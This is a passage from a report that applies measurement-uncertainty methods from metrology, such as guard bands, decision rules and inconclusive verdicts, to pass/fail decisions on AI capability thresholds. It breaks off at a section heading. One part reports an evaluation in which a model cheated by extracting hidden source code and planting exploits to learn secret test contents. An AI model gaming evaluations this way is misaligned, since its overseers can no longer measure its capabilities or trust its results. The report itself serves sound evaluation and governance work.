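# Measurement uncertainty in pass/fail decisions about AI capability thresholds

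## What a pass/fail verdict on a capability threshold involves

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI model capability at which a law or company policy requires safeguards, notification or a halt. Testers give the model tasks and score the results to judge whether it has reached that level. The verdict is a *pass* if they conclude that the model is below the threshold, so those requirements do not apply, and a *fail* if they conclude that it is at or above it. The score is an estimate that chance can raise or lower and a badly run test tends to lower, so either verdict can be wrong. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with the same problem in testing things such as ball bearings and blood samples, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from that field.

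### Who sets thresholds and what follows from crossing one

AI developers have written most of the capability thresholds now in use. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the line of that promise most important for testing: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Each framework ties stronger security and deployment controls to stated levels of capability.

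The verdict can affect when a developer deploys a model and whether it must apply safeguards during development. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced that version, describes High capability as able to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as able to introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

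Developers do not always reach a clear verdict. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the model as Astra and called the evidence preliminary. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. "Cannot rule out" is neither a pass nor a fail, so a policy needs a rule for what happens next. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also left room for unclear verdicts. It allowed a model to stay under the existing safeguards if tests showed it to be "sufficiently below the relevant Capability Thresholds". The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. A score just under the threshold was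 evidently not meant to be enough, but the quoted wording does not specify how far below it a model had to be.

Legislators have tended to base thresholds on training compute, which is easier to measure than capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the elementary steps of computer arithmetic), and it places stricter requirements on the providers of such models. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which was rescinded in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's Act by signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which also commits them to judging whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

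A compute threshold is set on the amount of computation used to train a model, a capability threshold on what the model can do, and a risk threshold on the combined likelihood and severity of harm. Under US aviation guidance, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three but find estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then decide mainly by capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise treats capability as the workable compromise and compute as an initial filter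 at best, since a smaller model may have harmful capabilities and a larger one only benign ones.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that capability thresholds often leave out other circumstances that determine the risk, such as the threat landscape. Even a correct pass shows only that the model is below the threshold, not that the threshold is in the right place. In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among the questions still unanswered.

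### Measured value, true value and error

This report uses an invented example to explain its terms and, later, its methods. In the example, a policy sets its threshold at a true success rate of 20% on a defined set of tasks. Testers give the model 100 of these tasks, one attempt each, and it solves 14. They must then decide whether the model is below the threshold.

The 14% is the *measured value*, but the threshold concerns the *true value*. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, published by OIML (the International Organization of Legal Metrology), defines a true value as one "consistent with the definition of a quantity". Here it is the share of the defined tasks that the model would solve over an endless run of trials, in a test that brought out everything the policy is meant to count. Nobody can observe that share, so the testers must infer it from the 14 solved tasks.

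Error is the measured value minus the true value, and it has two components. *Random error* varies unpredictably between repeated measurements. If the testers ran another 100 trials, they might count 11 solved tasks, or 17. *Systematic error* stays constant or varies predictably across repetitions. Suppose the policy is about what a model can do with a full set of software tools, but the testers supplied none. Every repetition would then tend to give too low a result. This is an example of under-elicitation, a failure to get the model to show its full capability, which is the systematic error that causes the most undeserved passes in AI testing.

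Since the testers do not know the error, they describe how large it could plausibly be. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring. *Standard uncertainty*, written u, expresses that doubt as a standard deviation. For a success rate it takes a short calculation. Treat the 100 tasks as independent trials, each with the same probability p of success. A trial counts 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n such trials has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and u is the square root of that:

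u = √(0.14 × 0.86 / 100) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points.

Strictly, p should be the true rate, but that is unknown, so the calculation uses the measured 14%. If p were 20%, u would be 4.0 points, a difference too small to change the conclusion.

*Expanded uncertainty*, written U, is a multiple of u, usually 2u, which is about 7 points here. If the uncertainty about the true value follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 95% of that distribution lies within U of the estimate. For this model, that range is about 7% to about 21%, and the threshold is just inside it.

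That is one reason why "14 is less than 20" does not settle the matter. The arithmetic also works from the other end. A model whose true success rate is exactly 20%, and which has therefore reached the threshold, would solve 14 or fewer of 100 tasks about 8% of the time through chance alone. A model with a true rate of 10% would solve 14 or more about 12% of the time. The score fits a model at half the threshold only somewhat better than it fits a model at the threshold. (The 8% is not the probability that this particular model has crossed the line. That probability depends also on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.)

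Treating the tasks as independent is a simplification that can make the test look more precise than it is. Test writers often build several tasks from one template, and a model that can do one of them can usually do the others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 100 tasks are 50 pairs of near-duplicates and the model always solves both members of a pair or neither. The 14 solved tasks are then 7 solved pairs out of 50. The measured value is still 14%, but u rises to about 4.9 points and the top of the 95% range rises to almost 24%. The calculations that follow use 3.5 points because it is easy to check by hand, but a real evaluation would have to justify that figure.

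A larger problem is that these figures cover only random error. Suppose the model's true rate is 22%, but the missing tools lower its average score to 16%. By chance, it completes two fewer tasks than expected, and the testers count 14. If they ran 10,000 trials instead, the effect of chance would average out, the score would settle close to 16%, and the 95% range would shrink to about 15.3% to 16.7%. The testers would then pass, with great confidence, a model that is over the threshold, because repetition reduces random error but not systematic error. JCGM warns that leaving out a meaningful source of uncertainty can lead to wrong decisions in conformity assessment, the general term for checking whether something meets a requirement.

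Metrologists either correct a result for a known systematic effect or leave it uncorrected and add a component to the uncertainty to allow for it. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the international guide to pass/fail verdicts that metrologists cite as JCGM 106, assumes that corrections have already been made. It also assumes that the item has a single measurable property, defined in enough detail to have an essentially unique true value. A success rate on a fixed set of tasks can come close to that, but "the ability to help a novice build a weapon" must first be turned into a quantity. Much of the work in applying metrology to AI thresholds goes into meeting these two assumptions, which is harder than using the formulas.

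### The four outcomes

A model is either below the threshold or not, and the verdict is either pass or fail, so there are four possible outcomes. In the invented case, they look like this.

| | True success rate below 20% | True success rate 20% or higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: pass** | Valid pass | False pass. The model escapes safeguards that the policy requires; the public usually bears the cost. |
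| **Verdict: fail** | False fail. The developer pays for safeguards or delay that the policy did not call for. | Valid fail |

A model at exactly 20% has crossed the threshold. This differs slightly from the convention in industrial inspection, where an item exactly at the limit normally conforms.

Metrologists name the probabilities of the two errors after the people who tend to suffer from them. The probability of a false pass is the *consumer's risk*, because a buyer accepts the item as fit for use. The probability of a false fail is the *producer's risk*, because the manufacturer is left with a good item that it cannot sell. These terms fit AI only loosely. The people whom a dangerous model could harm may never have used it or bought anything from its developer, and a false fail also hurts customers who would have put the model to harmless use. Still, false passes broadly harm others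 while false fails harm the developer, which gives a developer that tests its own models a financial reason to worry more about false fails.

Inspectors and AI evaluators use opposite names for the mistake of passing something that should fail. OIML's JCGM 106 calls this false acceptance a "false positive", because a positive result in an inspection means that the item conforms. AI evaluators are usually looking for a dangerous capability, so for them a positive result means they have found it, and missing a capability that the model has is a "false negative". Somebody who reads a recommendation to keep false positives rare could therefore end up protecting the wrong party. The rest of this report uses "false pass" and "false fail" instead.

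An example from the guide shows how the four outcomes can divide up. A machine makes precision resistors, and on average 90 of every 100 meet the specification. An inspector measures each one with a fast but imperfect ohmmeter. Of the 90 good resistors, 83 pass and 7 fail, and of the 10 bad ones, 1 passes and 9 fail. The inspection reduces the share of defective resistors among those sent to customers from 10% to about 1%.

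The risk of a false pass in this factory depends on which resistors are counted. It is 1 in 100 among all resistors, 1 in 10 among the bad ones, and 1 in 84 among those that passed. Somebody designing a test for AI models will want the equivalent of the 1 in 10 figure, which is how often the test would pass a model that is really over the threshold. Once a model has passed, the person interpreting the result will want the equivalent of the 1 in 84 figure, which is the probability that the model is over the threshold anyway. The factory can work out both from its production records. An AI developer with one new model has no batch of similar models to count, so it has to get the second figure from other evidence.

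The factory also made seven times as many false fails as false passes, because it deliberately set its acceptance limits slightly tighter than the specification, leaving what metrologists call a guard band. Of the 16 resistors it rejected, 7 were good. Looser limits would have saved some of those 7 but let more bad resistors through. OIML's JCGM 106 explains that when the production process and instrument are fixed, changing the limits to lower one risk raises the other. A more accurate instrument can reduce both risks but costs more. The guide gives a method for calculating the two risks but treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

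## Stating the threshold so that it can be measured

The 20% threshold in the invented example was easy to work with because it was a number attached to a defined set of tasks. Most real thresholds are stated in words, so two competent testers can apply the same one to the same model and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

### Definitional uncertainty

Metrologists call the quantity that somebody intends to measure the *measurand*. In the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, JCGM uses the term *definitional uncertainty* for the doubt about a result that remains because a definition can only go into so much detail. It is the practical minimum for any measurement of that quantity, and only a change in the definition can alter it. (The standards bodies ISO/IEC put a draft of the vocabulary's next edition to a ballot in April 2026, so the wording may change.)

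A one-metre steel rod expands by about a quarter of a millimetre when it warms from 10°C to 30°C. If the definition of its length does not give a temperature, even a laser that reads to a thousandth of a millimetre cannot determine which length is meant.

The same thing happens to the invented threshold if it is defined as solving 20% of the tasks, without specifying how many attempts the model gets at each. The model scored 14% with one attempt per task. Suppose that is also its true average. With five attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, the result depends on how the successes are spread. If the model always solves the same 14 tasks and never the others, it still scores 14%. If it has a 14% chance at every task on every attempt, it scores 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%. Running 10,000 trials would cut the expanded uncertainty due to chance from 7 percentage points to 0.7,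 but it would not narrow the gap between 14% and 53%.

### What current wordings leave open

OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are among the most closely watched capability thresholds. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. The table compares what each threshold sentence specifies. OpenAI's wordings come from its April 2025 framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the Anthropic wordings, which date from April 2026.

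| Threshold | Actor | Baseline for comparison | Tools and budget | How much, or how often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Open | "Meaningful" assistance |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Open | Open | Open | Open; targets are "reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | The model alone, or given only a high-level goal | Open | "Tool-augmented", no budget | "Many" critical systems, under one of two alternative criteria |
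| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Open | Open | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Open | Open | "Significantly help" |

None of the five includes a success rate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found the same in its members' biological thresholds, which all describe the help a model gives as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and leave developers to judge what those words mean.

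The choice of baseline matters as much. Suppose novices complete a laboratory procedure 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 15% of the time with everything available today, and 20% of the time with the new model. The model quadruples their success rate compared with the 2021 baseline, but raises it by a third compared with today's. The Frontier Model Forum sees an argument for fixing the baseline year, because if each new model is compared only with the last, a series of small gains can hide a dangerous rise in absolute capability. It also warns that a fixed year may be too inflexible as the wider risk changes, and it treats the choice as unresolved.

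OpenAI specifies some of the missing detail elsewhere in its framework, but not the budget. Its testers are to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). Anthropic has become less specific on some points. In 2025 it defined its threshold for helping people with basic scientific training by comparing full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, and it assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year. The CB-1 sentence specifies neither the comparison nor the attackers' resources.

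Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.7. In documentation quoted by Anterola and colleagues, it wrote of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". It added that if CB-2 was taken "at face value", many existing models already gave significant help to the actors described, but that this reading did not match the risks the policy was about. Formally, it concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Further testing could not have settled which reading to use, because the readings differ on what "significant help" means, not on what the model did. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May to follow the intended threat more closely.

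A threshold's wording can also loosen when someone applies it. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes a model that finds, "without human intervention", working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". When the company designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* paraphrased this as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs a person's help twice a day would fit the paraphrase but not the original. OpenAI may have meant the paraphrase only for a general audience, but a developer could use the same latitude to pass a model. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

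### How a scoring choice can outweigh chance

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR therefore had to decide how to score attempts in which it detected cheating.

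| Treatment of cheated attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

On the standard method, the top of the interval is about 3.5 times the estimate. Counting the cheated attempts as successes multiplies the estimate by at least 23. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and made the interval so wide that it was almost useless. The choice also changes how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the 270-hour figure would put the model far ahead of it.

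How to score cheated attempts depends on what the threshold is for. If it concerns honest software work, counting them as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. If the threshold concerns hacking, breaking into the test environment may be evidence of the capability that worries people. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It also noted that the prompts and the exact task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a stricter scoring rule alone would not have removed the problem.

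### From a phrase to a number

OpenAI's High cyber threshold includes automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Somebody who wanted to turn that into a measurable quantity would have to make five decisions, roughly in this order:

1. *Threat model.* Decide who attacks whom, and what they could do without the model. It might be a criminal group of modest skill trying to take over the network of a mid-sized company.
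2. *Task population.* Describe the whole class of tasks that the score should represent and how to draw a sample from it. "Reasonably hardened" becomes a list of defences that every simulated network must have.
3. *Elicitation conditions.* Fix the version of the model, its tools and scaffold, the computing budget, and the number of attempts per task.
4. *Scoring rule.* Decide what counts as success, and what to do about partial completions, hints from a person, cheating and faulty tasks.
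5. *Numerical limit.* Choose the success rate at which the threat becomes serious enough to require safeguards, and explain why.

Each decision reduces definitional uncertainty but makes the measurement somewhat less relevant. A success rate on twenty simulated networks is far better defined than "cyber operations", but the concern is attacks on real networks. The threat model has to come first because people need it to judge whether the later choices still represent the danger.

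Anterola and colleagues apply most of these steps to a minimum cyber threshold that all companies could share. Their task, TLO, is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if its rate of completing all 32 steps were distinguishable from zero. The test would use a fixed scaffold, a number of trials set in advance and a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). They fix the budget because results on TLO improved by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and showed no sign of levelling off. Early models never completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

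The weak point is the numerical limit. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, the proposal counts a model as over the line only if the lower end of an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero. But the lower end of such an interval is above zero whenever there is at least one success. With 1 completion in 10 trials, it is about 0.25%. A single completion is therefore enough to put a model over the line, and the verdict depends heavily on the number of trials. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would trigger the rule 40% of the time in 10 trials and 92% of the time in 50. Anterola and colleagues chose a zero/non-zero boundary because a specific figure such as 5% is easier to dispute. That is true, but their choice moves the dispute to the number of trials, where fewer people will notice it.

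### Deriving the limit from expected harm

A limit is easier to defend if it follows from the harm that people want to avoid. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues estimate that harm by multiplying three quantities for each type of attack:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the model and add up the differences across ten types of attack. Another multiplier accounts for how the developer releases the model, and is set at 1 for open public access through an API (a connection for outside software).

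In the enterprise ransomware example, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. The calculation assumes that a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts and that 60% of these would succeed, since Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 trials. That adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The added cost across all ten types is $67.9 billion a year. To bring this under $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what open access allows. The $1 billion figure is a reference point from California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, but the comparison is loose because the law's figure is for a single incident and the calculation covers a year.

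Some of these inputs are based on data. The baseline total of $500 billion a year comes from a published estimate that draws on victim surveys and security spending, although its 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The completion rate comes from a test on a simulated network. Most of the rest is the authors' judgement, as they acknowledge. They divided the $500 billion among the ten types of attack so that the parts would add up to the total. They also chose the number of extra attempts and the multipliers for restricted access without citing a source. In one check, multiplying success probabilities phase by phase gave a completion rate of 8.4% for this kind of attack, far below the 60% measured on the simulated network.

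The guesses also account for most of the result. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other low-skill attacks, whose success rates do not depend on the network test. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the chain would still cause $49.9 billion of extra harm. The calculation is meant to explain why the first completion matters, but it puts models at about fifty times the $1 billion reference or more whether or not they have completed the chain. Anterola and colleagues accept that their minimum does not depend on the dollar figures. It is based on the fact that no model before 2026 had completed the chain. The harm model is more useful for showing what to measure next, above all how well restricted access keeps attackers out.

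The paper proposes no working threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that all three quantities are hypothetical, and there are no outcomes to check an estimate against. The paper does say that a threshold would require evidence of substantial help at the stages that now stop most attackers, such as acquiring materials and delivering the weapon. Existing tests provide the least information about those stages.

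For automated AI research, the thresholds use the speed of progress instead of harm. Anthropic's threshold in April 2026 was twice the normal rate of progress, meaning two years' worth in one year. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate, sustained "for several months". Twice the rate for a year yields one extra year of normal progress. Five times the rate for *m* months yields 4*m*/12 extra years, which is also one year if *m* is 3. The proposed common threshold is therefore five times the trend for at least three months. The two thresholds match only if "several" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's requires twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

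### The case for leaving thresholds qualitative

In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic said that AI was developing too fast for it to specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold. This concern has considerable merit, because tests become obsolete. Leading models already score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and a test on which all models score near the maximum cannot separate a model at the threshold from one far beyond it. A threshold described in words, such as helping novices make weapons, does not become obsolete in this way. Developers can also game a numerical threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that a company could stay under their limit on the speed of progress by delaying a release, since doubling the time between two releases halves the calculated rate, whatever the newer model can do.

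A vaguely worded threshold can be gamed too, though, and more easily, because a developer can decide what it means after seeing the results. Tests do become obsolete, but a policy can plan to replace them. It can keep that wording as a statement of purpose and attach a dated test specification, published before each round of testing, with a condition for retiring it. Once models saturate the test, or a developer has trained on its tasks, a low score no longer counts as a pass and someone must write a new specification. The old and new versions measure different things, so testers should run some models on both before comparing scores.

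OpenAI already does part of this. Its automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", levels of performance fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The final determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Using judgement protects against a poor proxy, but it brings the open wording back into the final decision. Requiring the company to publish its reasons whenever it overrides an indicative threshold would keep most of the protection.

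Biological weapons are the hardest case because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone build one from start to finish. Some step will always remain unproven, and anyone who wants to conclude that a model is below CB-2 can point to it. One proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on things a developer can measure, such as how long trial participants take to finish a task or how much correction the model's work needs. Partial evidence would then trigger precautions the developer had already committed to. These warning levels are hard to choose because current biological tests mostly cover planning and design, where models already do well. Levels based on whatever is easiest to measure could therefore be triggered constantly without indicating much about the steps that still hold attackers back.

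### When more than one reading remains

Some vagueness will remain, particularly when testers apply a threshold that somebody else wrote. They can list the reasonable interpretations, work out the verdict under each, and report whether the verdicts differ.

METR's figures illustrate this, if we take the intervals at face value and suppose that a policy had set a limit on the time horizon. If the limit were 4 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed it under all three treatments of cheating, so the scoring dispute wouldn't need to be settled. If the limit were 100 hours, the model would be below it if cheated attempts counted as failures and above it if they counted as successes. If they were discarded, the result would be inconclusive. An honest report would give all three results and attribute the difference to the scoring rule. Averaging the three estimates would give about 117 hours, which doesn't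 correspond to any interpretation of the threshold and hides the disagreement.

The same check applies to the speed of AI progress. Anterola and colleagues compare Claude Mythos Preview with an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, and find progress at 2.66 times the earlier trend. The figure is 3.29 times when the comparison is with the more recent Opus 4.6. Both are below their limit of five, so the choice of comparison model does not affect the verdict, but the choice of limit might. Both figures exceed the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, although that threshold concerns a full year of progress and also requires that automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. Reporting only the comparison with five would make the result look more settled than it is.

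Testers need to list the readings of the threshold before they see any scores. Otherwise a developer that dislikes a verdict can usually find another reading, and one that wants a pass can leave out the reading under which it wouldn't get one.

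## Choosing the decision rule before the test

Testers can agree on the tasks, the tools and the scoring and still disagree about whether 14 solved tasks out of 100 earn a pass. A decision rule settles this in advance by stating how the verdict will account for measurement uncertainty. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that gives pass/fail verdicts to agree on a decision rule with its customer, unless the specification already contains one. Two guides help laboratories choose a rule. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) is from ILAC, the international association of laboratory accreditation bodies, and *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) is from UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body. Both rely on JCGM 106, OIML's guide to pass/fail verdicts.

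The main rules are versions of one formula. If T is the threshold, A the acceptance limit (the highest measured score that still earns a pass) and w the guard band between them, then

A = T − w, with w = rU

where U is the expanded uncertainty, 2u, and r is a number that somebody has to choose. If r is zero, there is no guard band, and the rule is simple acceptance. A positive r puts the acceptance limit below the threshold, which is guarded acceptance. A negative r puts it above the threshold, which is guarded rejection.

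### Simple acceptance

Under simple acceptance, testers compare the measured score directly with the threshold. In the invented example, a model that solves 19 or fewer of the 100 tasks passes, and one that solves 20 or more fails. The rule is also called "shared risk", because the producer and the user of an item both agree to accept the mistakes.

Those mistakes are common near the threshold. If a score falls almost exactly on the limit and the uncertainty is symmetrical, half of the plausible true values lie on each side, so either verdict has about a 50% chance of being wrong. Similarly, in the invented test, a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would solve 19 or fewer tasks, and so falsely pass, 46% of the time.

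The rule works well when the true rate is far from the threshold. A model with a true rate of 10% would fail only about 0.2% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would pass about 0.9% of the time. A factory whose products are nearly all well inside the specification can therefore use simple acceptance and make few errors. Simple acceptance suits AI developers less well, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last, and eventually one will be close to the threshold.

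### Guarded acceptance

Guarded acceptance makes false passes rarer by requiring a score some distance below the threshold. To find out how much rarer, suppose that a model's true value is exactly T and that its measured scores follow a normal distribution around T with standard deviation u. The model passes only if its score is at least w below the average, which is w/u standard deviations. The probability of that is

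maximum false-pass probability = 1 − Φ(w/u)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. This is a maximum because a model further over the threshold would pass less often. With no guard band, w/u is 0 and the formula gives 50%. A guard band of 1.28u brings the figure down to 10%, 1.645u to 5%, 2u to 2.3%, and 3u to about 0.1%.

Metrologists usually get to this formula from the other end. They take an item whose measured value is exactly at the acceptance limit and ask how likely it is that the true value is over the threshold. The two calculations give the same number if u is constant and the testers knew little about the item beforehand. (A later section deals with what changes when they knew more.)

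The best-known guard band is w = U = 2u, which caps the probability of a false pass at 2.3%. OIML gives it as the default in ISO 14253-1, a standard for inspecting machined parts, and people still cite it as such, but it is out of date. The current edition, ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), replaced the fixed multiple with a default conformance probability of 95%, meaning that an item passes only if there is at least a 95% probability that its true value is within the specification. The change was meant to keep the risk constant. A guard band of 2u does not always correspond to the same risk, because a part may have both a minimum and a maximum size, and if the uncertainty is large compared with the gap between them, the true value could be beyond either limit. For a single upper limit, however, the new default is more lenient. The guard band shrinks to 1.645u, which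 ILAC lists as 0.83U, and the maximum false-pass probability rises from 2.3% to 5%. An AI policy would do better to state the probability than to cite "the ISO default", which is ambiguous unless the edition is named.

### Guarded rejection

Under guarded rejection, testers declare a limit exceeded only if the score is above it by a set margin. This protects against wrongly declaring a limit exceeded, and it suits cases where someone wants clear evidence before acting against a person or company.

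OIML uses speeding tickets as an example. The speed limit is 100 km/h, and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed. The police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was over the limit before they issue a ticket. For a normal distribution, 99.9% corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations, so the measured speed v must satisfy

v − 3.09 × 0.02v = 100

This gives v = 100/(1 − 0.0618), or about 107 km/h. A driver measured at 105 km/h gets no ticket, although the same calculation gives a probability of about 99% that the driver was speeding.

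European food inspectors use a milder version for pesticides. According to Čop (2023), *Statements of conformity provided by laboratories*, they treat a residue as over the legal maximum only if the measured value exceeds it by more than the expanded uncertainty, which gives at least 97.5% confidence. One of the AI proposals in the previous section is also guarded rejection, because it counts a model as over the threshold only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero.

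A score inside the margin supports only the statement "we did not find that the model crossed the threshold", which is much weaker than "we found that the model is below it". Similarly, the driver at 105 km/h avoided a ticket, but nobody has shown that he kept to the limit.

### Limiting the uncertainty itself

A policy can require more precise tests instead of moving the acceptance limit. Legal metrology, which covers instruments such as shop scales and fuel pumps, has often worked this way. In OIML's example, simple acceptance applies, so an instrument passes if its measured error is no larger than the maximum permitted error, provided that the expanded uncertainty is at most a third of the permitted error. If a scale may be wrong by up to 3 grams, the inspector has to measure its error with an expanded uncertainty of 1 gram or less.

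UKAS does not regard simple acceptance without such a condition as a decision rule. In its example, a specification allows a deviation of up to 1 in either direction, and the measured deviation is 0.5. If u is 0.1, the item almost certainly conforms. If u is 2, the probability that it conforms is 37%, and if u is 10, it is 8%. Simple acceptance would pass the item in all three cases. A customer can't agree to "accept the risk" of ignoring uncertainty, because nobody has worked out what the risk is. Some laboratories compare the score with the limit, announce a pass and then print the uncertainty next to it. UKAS rejects this too, since the uncertainty played no part in the decision. AI developers could easily fall into the same habit, because a confidence interval on a chart looks rigorous even if nobody used it to make the decision.

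A success rate has no obvious counterpart to the permitted error of a scale. One possible translation is to treat 0 to 20% as the permitted range, or 10 points either side of the middle, and to require U to be no more than a third of those 10 points, or 3.3 points. In the invented test U is about 7 points, so the testers could not use simple acceptance. To use it, they would need around 430 independent tasks, assuming the same score. The policy must also specify what happens if the test is not precise enough. Counting an imprecise test as a fail would give the developer a reason to run a larger one.

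A cap on measurement uncertainty reduces the number of models with doubtful verdicts, but a model right at the threshold would still pass about half the time. The cap also has to cover all of the uncertainty. In its guidelines on checking conformity, BSI, the British standards body, uses "uncertainty" to mean every source of variation in the result, including sampling. If the cap covered only chance, testers could meet it by adding tasks, without doing anything about missing tools.

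Anti-doping laboratories combine a guard band with a cap on measurement uncertainty. ILAC explains that the World Anti-Doping Agency adds 1.645 times a maximum acceptable standard uncertainty to the threshold for a substance. Every laboratory uses the resulting limit, however precise its own equipment, so an athlete gains nothing from a laboratory with worse instruments. In AI testing, a developer can make it harder to declare a threshold crossed by running a smaller test, unless the policy sets a minimum precision. Under guarded rejection at 5%, testers with 100 tasks would declare the 20% threshold crossed at 28 successes, or 28%. With only 25 tasks, they would need 9 successes, or 36%.

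### A third verdict

Some scores are too high for guarded acceptance and too low for guarded rejection. ISO calls this range the "uncertainty zone", where testers can verify neither that an item conforms nor that it doesn't. When a rule allows only two verdicts, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), an unchanged adoption of the ISO text, counts the zone as rejection if the inspector is trying to verify conformity and as acceptance if the inspector is trying to verify nonconformity.

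The alternative is to give the zone its own verdict. In an example from UKAS, a buyer of electronic diodes accepts those with at least a 95% probability of conforming, rejects those at 90% or below, and sets the rest aside as "undetermined". ILAC also describes a version with four verdicts, which splits the zone at the threshold into "conditional pass" and "conditional fail". Readers can then see which side of the threshold the score was on, but "conditional pass" sounds more reassuring than it should, because a conditional pass just below the threshold has close to a 50% chance of being wrong.

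Allowing a third verdict, inconclusive, is more honest than forcing a doubtful score into a pass or a fail, but it postpones the decision. BSI's guidelines explicitly give no rules for acting on an inconclusive result, so an AI policy must supply its own. OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra amounts to an inconclusive result. That result would have counted as a fail under guarded acceptance and as a pass under guarded rejection.

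### The rules applied to 14 out of 100

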